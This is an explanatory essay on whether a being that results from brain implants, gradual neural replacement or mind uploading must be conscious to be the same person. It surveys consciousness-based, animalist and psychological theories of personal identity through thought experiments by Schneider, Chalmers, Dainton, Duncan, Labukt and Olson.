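# Does a Brain-Enhanced or AI-Merged Being Have to Be Conscious to Be the Same Person?

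## What does it mean to ask whether a merged being is still you?

Personal identity is the branch of philosophy concerned with what people are and what it takes for someone to continue existing over time. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, the question often arose from the thought that people might continue to exist after they die. Brain implants and artificial intelligence (AI) raise it in a newer form. Suppose engineers join a person's brain to artificial systems, or replace it with them part by part. Is the resulting merged being still the same person, and does it have to be conscious to be that person?

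In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines that it is 2045 and you are out shopping. You walk into the Center for Mind Design, where a menu lists brain enhancements: Hive Mind, a chip that lets you experience the innermost thoughts of the people you love; Zen Garden, which brings on the meditative states of a Zen master; and Human Calculator, which gives you the mathematical abilities of a savant. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a more radical product, a bundle called Merge, which the shop will reportedly sell soon if clinical trials go as planned. Over five years, its enhancements gradually augment all of a customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud.

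Companies or governments might use the upgrades to spy on customers' thoughts, and perhaps only the wealthy could afford them. Even if the technology were medically safe and nobody abused it, the buyer might no longer exist at the end of the five years. A thing's essential properties are those it must have for as long as it exists. Turner and Schneider argue that a customer who knowingly trades one of these away for higher intelligence is in effect committing suicide, however well the resulting being does. But philosophers disagree about which properties are essential. Merge could fail its buyer by leaving behind a being that talks and acts like the customer but feels nothing, or one that has a rich inner life but is somebody else.

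### Consciousness, sameness and conditions

"Consciousness" has several uses. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. As you read this, for example, there is something it is like for you to see the words, hear noise in the room and feel your chair. Nagel chose the bat because its main sense, echolocation, is so unlike our senses that we cannot imagine the bat's experiences, although we readily believe it has some. Philosophers call having such experiences phenomenal consciousness, or consciousness for short. They distinguish it from access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not anyone feels it. A car's navigation system has something like access consciousness, because it can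 announce its position and use it to plan a route, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything.

Nagel also observed that a full description of how a system functions could fit a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but held that analyzing the concept of experience could not alone show this. The corresponding fear about Merge is zombification, the permanent loss of all consciousness while behavior and abilities stay the same. Dreamless sleep differs because experience returns on waking.

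"Same" is ambiguous too. Two poodles are the same in that they share the properties of dogs and, more closely, those of poodles. This is qualitative identity, and it comes in degrees. Numerical identity, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, holds only between a thing and itself, so two poodles are two dogs however alike they are. A thing can change its qualities and remain numerically the same, as when a cold pan becomes hot, an example from the Encyclopedia's *Identity Over Time*. Numerical identity is also transitive, which means that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. One person therefore cannot be identical to two distinct beings, which is a problem for any technology that can produce copies.

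Strictly speaking, you survive Merge if some being that exists afterward is numerically identical to you, meaning that it is you. When people say that a friend "isn't the same person" since her illness, they mean that she has changed in some important way, and they assume she still exists. The question about Merge is whether the original person still exists.

Finally, a necessary condition for something is one it cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, for example, oxygen is necessary for human life (though not sufficient, since an empty room can contain oxygen), and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Some evidence of identity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A court may rightly conclude from matching fingerprints that you are the culprit, but you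 could survive without fingers, and someone else could have prints just like yours.

Consciousness is not sufficient for being you, since your neighbor is also conscious. Whether it is necessary is disputed, and most of the difficulty about Merge depends on the answer.

### From an AI tool to an artificial successor

"Merging with AI" covers very different procedures. They fall into a rough order according to how much of the original brain stays at work.

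At the mild end, the AI is an external tool like a phone, a diary or a navigation system. It leaves the brain intact, so survival is hardly in question. Turner and Schneider point out that such tools can still matter to identity if identity depends on memory. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might use a device to keep memories she would otherwise lose, and on that view the device would strengthen her connection with her past.

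Implants can also be added to an intact brain. On January 28, 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, a region involved in controlling movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from his own neurons nearby, and the device sends them to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking of where it should go. This is more modest than Vance's description of AI fused into Arbaugh's brain. Vance also links the operation to what Silicon Valley calls "the Merge," the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

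Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech trial who uses his implant to give instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can then carry out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has tried this prototype with one person and has not published figures for its accuracy or reliability. Because the AI works outside the skull, the arrangement falls somewhere between a tool and an implant. Investors are funding closer links, and in January 2026 OpenAI joined a funding round for Merge Labs, a real startup with no connection to Schneider's imaginary product. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* gives the startup's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence," and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports that put the round at about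 $250 million.

Even chips that only add to the brain may raise the question of survival if there are enough of them. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who gets a chip for working memory, years later another that connects her to the internet, and then many more enhancements, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

Other implants take over work that brain tissue used to do. Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California has been developing an artificial hippocampus for people who can no longer form new memories because their hippocampus does not work properly. Turner and Schneider consider the distinction between supplementing and replacing working brain tissue the most important one for safety, and they advise future customers only to supplement it. Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if the mind depends on a working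 brain, a person who replaces too much of it with microchips will at some point kill herself, an effect she calls "brain drain." Whether a replacement chip is conscious on its own is a separate question from whether the whole person stays conscious with the chip in place. Few people suppose that a single neuron is conscious on its own, yet brains made of neurons are conscious.

In gradual replacement, the process continues until the whole brain has been replaced. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a hypothetical method called nanotransfer. Tiny devices, perhaps robots, enter the brain, and each attaches to one neuron. The device learns to simulate that neuron's behavior and learns how the neuron connects to others. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps handing the processing to a computer by radio, then moves on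 to another until no original neurons remain. If every new part does what the old one did, the result is a functional duplicate, a system whose parts interact in the same pattern of cause and effect as the original's, whatever they are made of. This assumes that a computer can simulate everything relevant that neurons do, which nobody has shown. Merge is gradual replacement spread over five years, with enhancements added.

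Scan-and-copy skips the intermediate stages. In the version that many people expect to come first, technicians freeze a brain, section it, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model. This model, called an upload, emulates that person's brain. Sectioning destroys the original brain. A sufficiently fine noninvasive scanner would leave the original person alive alongside the upload, but Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon.

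The artificial successor, a wholly artificial being that someone makes to carry on from a particular person, is the furthest from the original brain. Its makers need not scan a living brain. Chalmers considers a superintelligent AI that reconstructs Einstein from surviving records, such as writings, recordings and the testimony of people who knew him. One could also want a successor without expecting to be it. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book, Schneider notes that people who do not believe in a lasting self might still want a being with a higher form of consciousness to follow them, because they value such beings.

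### Will it be conscious, and will it be me?

Chalmers writes that the key question for anyone thinking of uploading out of self-interest is "will I survive?" He divides it into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

Chalmers describes two camps on consciousness. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, so every upload would be a zombie. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organization, so a functional duplicate in silicon can be conscious too. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but replies that we have no idea how neurons could be either.

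Showing that a merged being is conscious does not settle whether it is you. Suppose you have a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. Your twin has the same organization as you and, if the functionalists are right, the same kind of conscious states. Yet if someone kills you and spares your twin, you die. Having the same organization as you might therefore guarantee that a being is conscious without guaranteeing that it is you. Turner and Schneider draw the same distinction for brain enhancement in general, and warn that an uploaded copy may be conscious and still be someone else.

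An unfavorable answer about consciousness is more serious. Chalmers says that if all that remains of him is an upload that cannot have experiences, then arguably he does not exist at all, and at best he has "a sort of zombified existence." Together, the two questions have four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | A theory or case that fits it |
|---|---|
| Conscious, and you | Gradual replacement as Chalmers sees it: experience continues throughout, and the original person probably survives |
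| Conscious, but not you | An upload made by destroying your brain, if it has experiences; Turner and Schneider allow that it may be a mere copy |
| Not conscious, but still you | An irreversible vegetative state, on the view that you are a living organism |
| Neither conscious nor you | A Merge customer whose chips cannot support experience; Turner and Schneider doubt that such a zombie is a person at all |

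A merged being could conceivably be conscious or not, and be you or not. Theories disagree about which of these four combinations can actually occur. Anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary for survival has to rule out a being that is not conscious but is still you. If you are an organism, however, you can survive in a vegetative state. By the same reasoning, you would survive if chips in your brain ended your experience while your body lived on.

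### What a person might be

The outcome a customer should expect from Merge depends on what a person is, and there is no general agreement about that. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of identity, 17% toward a biological one, and 12% toward a "further-fact" view, on which identity is something beyond bodily and psychological continuity. The rest were undecided, did not know the subject well enough, or gave some other answer.

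Theories of personal identity fall into five main families. According to organism and brain theories, you are a living human animal (a view called animalism) or its brain, and you last as long as that physical thing does. According to psychological theories, you continue wherever there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character linked by cause and effect. Patternism, a psychological theory that many uploading enthusiasts favor, identifies you with the computational pattern that your brain carries out. Consciousness-based theories tie your survival to phenomenal continuity, the link between experiences in one unbroken stream, or between the capacities to have them. According to soul theories, you are at least partly an immaterial substance, and Merge preserves you only if that substance stays with the enhanced being. On the no-self view,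 there is no underlying person to survive or perish, so a customer could decide about Merge on other grounds, such as whether it would add to the happiness of future beings.

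## Would losing consciousness end you?

Consciousness-based theories give the most direct reason to think that a merged being must be conscious to be you. They imply that you could survive losing your body, memories or character. Philosophers have discussed them less than psychological and biological theories, and their defenders disagree about what phenomenal continuity requires. But many people share the idea behind these theories, that a future without any experience is not a future for you.

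### The zombie who takes your place

In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne (2005) suspect that many people would respond to the prospect of zombification much as they would to imminent death: "one aspect of my mind might survive, but I won't!" Chalmers has the same reaction to an upload without experiences.

A person who goes blind still exists and can miss her sight, but after zombification nobody is left to miss anything. Ivar Russøy Labukt (2023) shares this intuition, even though *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity* criticizes consciousness-based theories at length. Labukt thinks that irreversible zombification would end the person, not just take away some experiences that would be nice to have.

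The case is limited evidence. If functionalists are right, a functional duplicate of you could not be a zombie. Our horror at the prospect may also be about something other than ceasing to exist. An animalist can agree that permanent unconsciousness is as bad as death and still hold that the unconscious body is you.

Unger (2000), in *The Survival of the Sentient*, tries to show that our self-concern follows the mind. He suggests that we may adequately conceive of ourselves as beings who exist when, and only when, our minds do. To find out which future being you take yourself to be, he asks whether you would accept considerable pain now, for purely selfish reasons, to spare that being far greater pain later. If a surgeon were about to replace your heart with a plastic pump, you would accept the pain for the sake of the patient who wakes up. If you and your exact twin were about to exchange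 brains, you would accept the pain to spare the person with your brain, but not the person with your healthy original body and your twin's brain.

Unger holds that a being is you only if it is a proper object of your full self-concern. A zombie cannot feel pain, so it has no suffering for you to fear, and by this standard it would not be you. The argument assumes that self-concern and identity go together, and Unger acknowledges that some able philosophers deny this.

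People with severe dementia lose almost all their memories of past events and can no longer carry out long-term projects, and their characters may change dramatically. Labukt, drawing on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, points out that standard psychological theories seem to imply that you could never suffer from severe dementia, because you would cease to exist before reaching that stage. You would then have no direct selfish reason to make sure that the patient who develops from you gets good care, but most people think they would have one. Consciousness-based theories can explain this reason, since even the most seriously affected patients seem to keep the capacity for consciousness. The argument counts against psychological theories but not against animalism, because the patient is also the same living organism.

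### Moving a mind without its stream

Dainton and Bayne developed their theory in response to a puzzle by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Ninan (2021) explains in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that Williams claimed we judge the same body-switching case differently depending on how we imagine it. People seem to go with their psychology when we imagine the case from the outside, but to stay with their bodies when we imagine it from the inside.

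Erdenk (2015), in *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted*, retells two of the cases. The authorities plan to torture you but do not want to leave marks on your body. In one version, they copy your psychological states into another body and torture you there. You wake up feeling like yourself in a strange body, and the torture is as bad as you expected. In the other version, they store your psychology and give your brain somebody else's beliefs and memories until the torture is over. This is hardly reassuring, since you would still feel the pain. You seem to go with your psychology in the first case but stay with your body in the second.

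Dainton and Bayne think the puzzle arises because people conflate psychological continuity with phenomenal continuity. To separate the two, they imagine two devices, which Gottlieb (2021) describes in *Persistence Without Personhood*. A brain-state transfer device moves a person's memories, beliefs and character to another brain. A stream diverter redirects a person's flow of consciousness to another brain and leaves their psychology in the original one.

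In Scenario One, engineers use both devices on you and a man called Smith. Your psychology and your stream of consciousness move to Smith's brain, and his move to yours. Dainton and Bayne judge that you go with them, so physical continuity by itself does not preserve a person. In Scenario Two, the engineers use only the brain-state transfer device. Your memories are now in Smith's brain, and your brain holds his memories and character but still sustains your stream of consciousness. Dainton and Bayne judge that you stay where you were, again with your stream, so psychological continuity by itself does not preserve a person either.

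The two scenarios do not show that the stream alone is enough, because your psychology accompanies it in Scenario One and your brain does in Scenario Two. To test the stream alone, the engineers would have to use only the diverter, so that your experience continues in Smith's brain among Smith's memories. Erdenk reports that Dainton and Bayne considered the possible combinations and concluded that a person cannot persist without phenomenal continuity. They also proposed the Inseparability Thesis, which holds that all the experiences in a single, non-branching stream belong to one person. But nobody knows whether a stream could move from one brain to another, and some readers may have no clear opinion about where they would go.

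### An argument from a single thought

Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to avoid relying on reactions to imaginary cases. When you think that 2 + 2 = 4, you can be certain that this thought exists and that you are the one thinking it. Thinking takes time, even if only a few milliseconds, so Duncan concludes that you can be certain you have existed for as long as the thought took. The same reasoning applies to each short stretch that follows. Since identity is transitive, you last for as long as your unimpaired stream of consciousness continues.

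Duncan uses this result against rival theories. Suppose that while you are thinking the thought, aliens painlessly destroy your whole body except your cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, which they keep working normally. You notice nothing and finish the thought, so you still exist. But a detached cerebrum is not an animal, so animalism must be false. You also finish the thought if a mad neuroscientist erases all your memories of your own life in the same few milliseconds, so having such memories cannot be necessary for you to continue existing.

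Much depends on whether your certainty covers the beginning of the thought as well as its end. When you reach "4," you know who is thinking now, but you may only remember, or assume, that the same person thought the first "2." Duncan replies that seeming to think such a thought is the same as actually thinking it, just as, in clear cases, seeming to be in pain is the same as being in pain. A skeptic could accept this about each instant and still doubt it about a process that takes time.

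Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that continuous consciousness is sufficient for survival. To show that something like it is also necessary, Duncan eliminates the other candidates. If the continuation of your stream of consciousness guarantees that you survive, then survival can't require anything the stream can continue without, such as a living body or a store of memories. This rules out theories on which survival requires one such thing or several together, but not theories on which you survive if *either* your stream *or* your living body continues.

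Duncan objects that different people can each satisfy one of the alternatives in these theories. For example, a theory might say that you are whoever has your brain or your right arm. If surgeons attach Peter's right arm to Quinton, this theory implies that Quinton is Peter and that the one-armed man with Peter's brain is also Peter. But Quinton and the one-armed man are two people, so the theory contradicts itself. Duncan also finds such theories unmotivated and knows of nobody who defends one.

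This step matters a great deal for Merge, because such a theory would let a customer survive zombification as a living body. Its defenders could avoid the contradiction by adding that you survive as the body only if your stream of consciousness has not continued elsewhere. That would complicate the theory and make whether you are a certain body depend on events outside it. These are real drawbacks, but they are weaker grounds for rejecting the theory than the certainty with which Duncan's argument began.

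### From experience to the capacity for it

The arguments so far have concerned an unbroken stream of consciousness. Erdenk explains how Dainton and Bayne define such a stream. Some experiences are directly connected because you have them together, as when you see an actor move and hear him speak, or follow a plane for a moment as it crosses the sky. Dainton calls these experiences co-conscious. Your experiences at breakfast and dinner are not co-conscious, but they are phenomenally continuous if a chain of overlapping direct connections joins them. A stream defined this way usually lasts about 16 hours, until you fall asleep.

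If you were simply your stream of consciousness, you would die every night in dreamless sleep, and a new person would wake up in your bed. The philosopher Galen Strawson defends a view of this kind and admits that it is highly revisionist. Johan Gustafsson suggests instead that the last experience before a dreamless sleep and the first one after it can be co-conscious, as if nothing had come between them. Labukt replies that Gustafsson relies on very few introspective reports. Even if Gustafsson is right about ordinary sleep, the stream view still implies that one night on which the two experiences failed to join would replace you with somebody else.

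Most defenders of consciousness-based theories therefore say that your *capacity* for consciousness must continue, whether or not you are using it. A sleeper has this capacity because an alarm clock would wake her. Dainton justifies this change in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves* by arguing that if subjects of experience were essentially conscious, they could not survive periods of unconsciousness. In *The Sense of Self* (2016), he holds that subjects consist only of capacities for experience.

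A theory of this kind has to explain what makes a capacity tomorrow the same as your capacity today. Answering that both belong to you would be circular, since that is what the theory is meant to account for. Dainton and Duncan offer different answers.

In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton (2008) explains personal identity in terms of co-consciousness. Capacities for experience belong to the same person at a given time if the experiences they produce, or would produce if active, occur together in one consciousness. Capacities at neighboring moments belong to the same person if the experiences they produce, or would produce, flow into each other. You are the same person as a child in an old photograph if an unbroken chain of such links connects you. The links hold during dreamless sleep because your capacities would have produced connected experiences if someone had woken you.

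On Duncan's account, you have the capacity for consciousness if your physical parts are arranged so that you are conscious or would be if appropriately stimulated. The stimulation may not add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes. Shaking, cold water and CPR therefore qualify, but a frontal lobe transplant does not if that lobe is among the parts responsible. You keep the same capacity from one moment to the next if you would have one uninterrupted stream of consciousness across both moments. Duncan suggests that this requires enough shared parts to produce consciousness without the parts that differ. Over a lifetime, a chain of these overlaps is enough, so all the parts can eventually change.

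McMahan's version is stricter. Gottlieb reports that, for McMahan, even minimal rational self-concern requires the physical and functional continuity of the brain regions that produce consciousness.

In a review of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self*, Uzgalis (2008) objects that the theory is much less intuitive once capacities for consciousness replace streams of consciousness. Many people arguably have the same range of possible experiences, so having your range cannot make someone you. Dainton could answer that his links between capacities depend on which experiences would flow together, not on how similar they are. But he does not let causal connections bridge gaps in consciousness, and without them Uzgalis finds it hard to see what would make one of many similar later streams the continuation of yours.

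### Is an unused capacity enough?

Labukt raises a more general difficulty. Suppose your eyes are closed and you will go on tasting a piece of chocolate for the next ten seconds. It is hard to believe that you could no longer exist by the end, even if aliens gave you a new body and new memories. If the person at the end were going to be either tortured or given more chocolate, you would surely care which.

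In a case Labukt calls the Conspiracy, aliens anesthetize you and Barack Obama. They destroy your body and all of your brain except the neural basis of your capacity for consciousness, which they put in Obama's brain in place of his own. Hours later someone wakes up who looks, talks and thinks like Obama and reminisces about being re-elected president. On the capacity view, that person is you. Labukt expects more people to doubt this than if a continuous stream of consciousness had connected your experiences to the reminiscing. Labukt finds the same conflict over whether you would survive a very fast replacement of the neurons that produce consciousness.

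However, whether you survive an operation should not depend on whether you are under anesthesia, so you survive either both versions of the Conspiracy or neither. Defenders of the capacity view can start from the conscious version, where survival seems obvious, and extend that judgment to the unconscious one. Unger argued in his earlier book *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990) that we should reason the other way, trusting our judgments about cases without a continuing experience because imagining one distracts us.

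If Unger is right, the chocolate case and the stream diverter scenarios lose much of their force. Duncan's argument would not be directly affected, since he claims that it rests on knowledge, not intuition. The zombie case contains no continuing experience to distract us, but the lack of experience may itself mislead us. Because you cannot imagine being a zombie from the inside, it is easy to conclude that you would not be there. That does not follow, since you cannot imagine dreamless sleep from the inside either, and you exist through that.

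### Coma and the operating table

The capacity view handles dreamless sleep, ordinary anesthesia and some comas well, such as those that doctors induce with drugs, because none of these damages the parts of the brain that produce consciousness. But in other reversible comas, structural damage probably leaves the brain temporarily unable to produce consciousness, however much anyone stimulates it. Few people would doubt that a patient who recovers normal mental functioning after such a coma is the same person who fell into it.

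Labukt illustrates the problem with a series of imagined tonsil operations. In each, you are unconscious throughout, and someone wakes up at the normal time with a brain made of exactly the same matter in the same arrangement. In the mildest case, the surgeon accidentally gives you a drug that makes small but important changes to the parts of your brain that produce consciousness, and your brain reverses them on its own. In the next case, your brain cannot reverse them, so the surgeon quickly gives you a second drug that does. In the more drastic cases, the surgeon wrecks those parts with a laser, or removes them and dissolves them in acid, and an extremely advanced machine then puts every particle back in its place.

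Whether you survive depends on what a theory requires to continue:

| What must continue | Dreamless sleep | Brain reverses the damage | Surgeon reverses the damage | Parts destroyed and rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream itself (Strawson) | No | No | No | No |
| An intact capacity (Duncan) | Yes | No | No | No |
| A capacity, or the brain's power to regain it unaided (Dainton and Bayne) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
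| A capacity that needs at most minor repairs (Dainton's looser option) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The matter that produces consciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Duncan accepts that on his view people cannot go out of existence and come back. In his example, Aurora loses the capacity for consciousness in a brain injury, and on his stated view the woman who wakes up after the brain heals is not Aurora. He says readers who dislike this result could allow gaps in the chain, as long as the right causal dependence or overlap of parts connects the two sides of each gap. Dainton and Bayne found a similar result "highly implausible," so they also count a brain that will regain the capacity if left to itself under normal conditions. But then whether you survive depends on whether your brain can recover by itself or needs treatment, and it is hard to see why that should matter.

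Dainton's looser option avoids this by counting any capacity that fairly minor alterations could restore, whoever makes them. But damage comes in degrees, and no particular degree clearly marks the end of a person. Dainton admits that the option leaves a wide range of borderline cases and counts this against it. Looser requirements also make the Conspiracy a bigger problem for the theory. Even if the aliens also destroyed part of the tissue that produces your consciousness and repaired what remained with Obama's neurons, the theory would still imply that you woke up as the former president.

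Someone could say that surviving the gap requires only that the same matter produce consciousness before and after it. This gives the result Labukt favors in every operation, but brains constantly replace their matter. Most of the matter behind your experience of reading this sentence will probably have left your brain within a few months, and on this view you would go with it. Making an exception for slow, natural replacement does not help, because if aliens collected the discarded matter over the years and rebuilt the old mechanism in a new body, you would be in two places at once. An indivisible soul would avoid these problems, since it cannot lose parts, but few philosophers find souls promising.

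Labukt does not conclude that consciousness-based theories are false, since their rivals also fail when they have to specify exactly what must continue. The operations weaken the zombification argument less than they weaken the theories built on it. They suggest that you could survive losing the capacity for consciousness for a while, but not that you could survive losing it forever. Labukt still thinks that existing in the future requires some sort of conscious life then.

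### What the chips would have to do

If that requirement is correct, Merge is safe only if the being at the end of the five years can be conscious, however well it thinks and talks. Not every chip has to contribute to consciousness. On consciousness-based theories, a patient with severe dementia survives the loss of her memories, so an artificial hippocampus that stores memories without any experience of its own need not threaten its owner's survival, provided the rest of her brain can still produce consciousness. But chips that replace the parts of the brain that produce consciousness must sustain the capacity for it themselves.

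Nobody can yet tell customers which parts those are. Duncan says we do not know whether consciousness needs the whole brain, only the cerebrum or only some portions of it, or whether it needs biological material at all. He allows that silicon chips might gradually replace a person's brain without her losing the capacity for consciousness. Dainton is more confident, and writes that you would survive with your range of potential experiences unchanged "even if one's brain has been turned into a lump of silicates."

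But it would not be enough for a new part to be conscious. If surgeons destroyed the mechanism that produces your consciousness and later installed a perfect copy, you would not survive on either criterion. Duncan's rules out survival because the copy would share no parts with the original, and Dainton's does because the copy's experiences could not be co-conscious with yours.

The chips might also fail. If one lost power and its owner blacked out, Duncan would presumably count switching it back on as stimulation, since that neither adds nor rearranges parts, and the owner would wake up as herself. If the fault had damaged the chip's circuits and a technician had to rebuild them, then on Duncan's stated view the owner would have died and someone new would have woken up. On Dainton's looser option, she would survive as long as the repair was minor.

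## Could you continue to exist without consciousness?

According to consciousness-based theories, you cannot exist without the capacity for experience. Animalists and many psychological theorists think you could. Illusionists think nobody has the felt quality that zombification is supposed to remove. Gottlieb agrees that you need the capacity for experience to exist, but argues that having it is not enough to keep you the same person.

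### The animal in the mirror

Eric Olson is the best-known defender of animalism. In *The Human Animal* (1997), which Unger quotes at length, he asks you to imagine that your heart stops and your brain goes without oxygen for ten minutes. The neurons of your cerebral cortex die and do not grow back, so you will never again remember, plan or be aware of anything. The lower parts of your brain withstand the lack of blood better and maintain breathing and digestion. The patient responds to light and sound, but not purposefully. Olson asks whether this patient is you, or no more you than a statue put up after your death.

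Olson thinks the patient is you. In his summary of the book in Abstracta's *Special Issue I* (2008), he starts from the fact that there is a human animal wherever you are, with your brain, sense organs and education. It would be strange if that animal could not think. But if it thinks and you are something else, two thinkers are reading this sentence. You could not know which one you were, because the animal would have the same grounds as you for believing that it was not the animal. Olson's solution is that you are the animal. Every human animal begins as an embryo with no mental life and may end in a vegetative state with none, so you can exist without a mind.

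Some opponents reply that human organisms do not think at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this risks implying that these organisms are zombies, which share our brains and behavior but feel nothing. Yet animalists have a similar problem. Your head also contains your brain, so it seems as likely as the animal to be what thinks your thoughts. Olson (2008), in *Replies*, admits that he has no good solution. He is reluctantly inclined to deny that heads exist as objects in their own right.

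The most common objection to animalism concerns brain transplants. If a surgeon moved your cerebrum into another head, the patient who woke up would have your memories and character, and most people think she would be you. On Olson's view, the surgeon has only moved an organ, as in a liver transplant, and you stay behind without a cerebrum. Animalists generally admit that this is hard to believe. Paul Snowdon tried to make it easier to believe by describing a different operation. Suppose a tumor will kill you unless surgeons replace your whole brain with a donor's. You would lose your memories, plans and preferences, and you might acquire the donor's. Yet perhaps the operation could save your life. If it could, a person does not always go where their brain goes.

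W. R. Carter imagined a vet mistakenly putting the brain of one cat, Felix, into the head of another, Jefferson. He thought Felix would plainly be the cat with Felix's old body, and he saw no reason to treat people differently. Unger answers by applying his pain test to a dog called Oscar. If Oscar's brain went into another dog's body, anyone who cared about Oscar would want to spare the dog with his brain from pain, not the one with his old body. But animalists deny that such concern is a guide to identity.

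Olson proposes that an animal lasts as long as its biological life, the process that takes in new matter, expels waste, fights infection and maintains the organism's complex structure. Scanning a brain does not move this process into a computer. As Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, you could not truthfully say of a computer that it was once an embryo of a few dozen cells. An artificial successor could therefore never be you, however rich its inner life, though it might still be a person. Animalists hold that *we* are organisms, not that all people are, so their view allows for intelligent robots who are people in the full sense.

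On this view, replacing your cerebral cortex with unfeeling chips would not end your existence, since your biological life would go on. Chips in the lower brain are a harder case. In *The Human Animal*, Olson claimed that a human life requires a working brainstem, the part of the brain that regulates functions such as breathing. In *The Role of the Brainstem in Personal Identity*, he concedes that Alan Shewmon seems to have refuted this. If an organism can live without a working brainstem, replacing its brainstem with an artificial one should not end its life either.

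Lynne Rudder Baker thought she could survive having a prosthesis take over her lower brain, and then having inorganic parts replace so much of the rest that she was no longer an animal. She called denying this "totally ad hoc." Olson replies that the denial follows from her being an organism, since an organism cannot become an inorganic machine. Baker's intuition is widespread. Francescotti (2021) finds it tempting to believe that we would persist through a sufficiently gradual replacement, and considers accounts that combine psychological and nonpsychological continuity to allow for this.

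Whether an implant becomes part of the animal also matters. *Animalism and Brains* describes a patient, Jones, whose heart has been replaced by a roomful of machinery. Jones has not grown to fill the room, and engineers who replace a component are not operating on Jones. If the same is true of an artificial cortex, it is equipment inside your skull and not part of you, so it might be conscious while you, the organism, were not. Animalists could avoid this odd result by treating implants as parts of the body, but they would then have to explain why an implant counts and Jones's machinery does not. A revised version of animalism requires the surviving animal to be at least minimally sentient, which would make zombification fatal after all.

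### Memories that a machine could hold

Most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have favored some psychological theory. These theories go back to John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as itself. Locke held that your identity reaches as far back as your consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts (Coseru 2024, *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*). Consciousness was therefore central to the theory at first, but it lost this place as philosophers repaired the theory's defects.

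If being the same person as someone simply meant remembering their experiences, identity would not be transitive. Suppose a student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers the law career but not the fine. The student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the old woman would not be the student. Dreamless sleep is also a problem, as it was for the stream view, because you remember nothing from it.

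Sydney Shoemaker's version replaces memory with causal dependence. A later being is psychologically *connected* with you if she has her mental states largely because you had yours, through the right sort of causal link. She is psychologically *continuous* with you if a chain of such connections joins you. The old woman is therefore continuous with the student through the lawyer. The account also handles the sleeper, because most of your beliefs existed while you slept and caused themselves to continue. The link must be of the right sort because you hold many beliefs that your mother taught you, and you are not your mother, as Olson and Witt (2020) note in *Against Person Essentialism*. Derek Parfit once proposed that, over any day, you need at least half as many direct connections as nearly every person actually has.

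Labukt objected that standard psychological theories seem to imply that nobody could survive into severe dementia. Olson and Witt conclude the opposite. A patient with severe Alzheimer's disease still has some of her earlier memories, tastes and preferences, preserved by her own nervous system, so by the usual definition she is psychologically continuous with her former self. She seems to have ceased to exist only if we assume that anyone who is a person must always be one, and so must always have intelligence and self-consciousness. Olson and Witt call this assumption an "unquestioned dogma." They compare a person who loses these powers to a lumberjack who takes up dressmaking and still exists, though no longer as a lumberjack. Labukt's objection therefore holds only against psychological theorists who accept this assumption, although many do.

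None of these definitions mentions experience. Whether a machine could satisfy them depends on what beliefs and memories are. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, your belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that seeing rain causes in you and that makes you take an umbrella if you want to stay dry. Any state with those causes and effects is that belief, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. If they are right, an artificial hippocampus could literally hold your memories, as the original did.

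Shoemaker argued that functionalism leads to a psychological theory of identity. He also thought you could survive a brain-state transfer that erased your original brain. *Functionalism and personal identity* (1998) defends part of this view, arguing that functional continuity without branching is sufficient for being the same person, but that functionalism does not make it necessary. You might therefore survive without functional continuity, perhaps as an organism. In *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?* (2002), Olson objects that Shoemaker's view implies that no organism could have mental properties.

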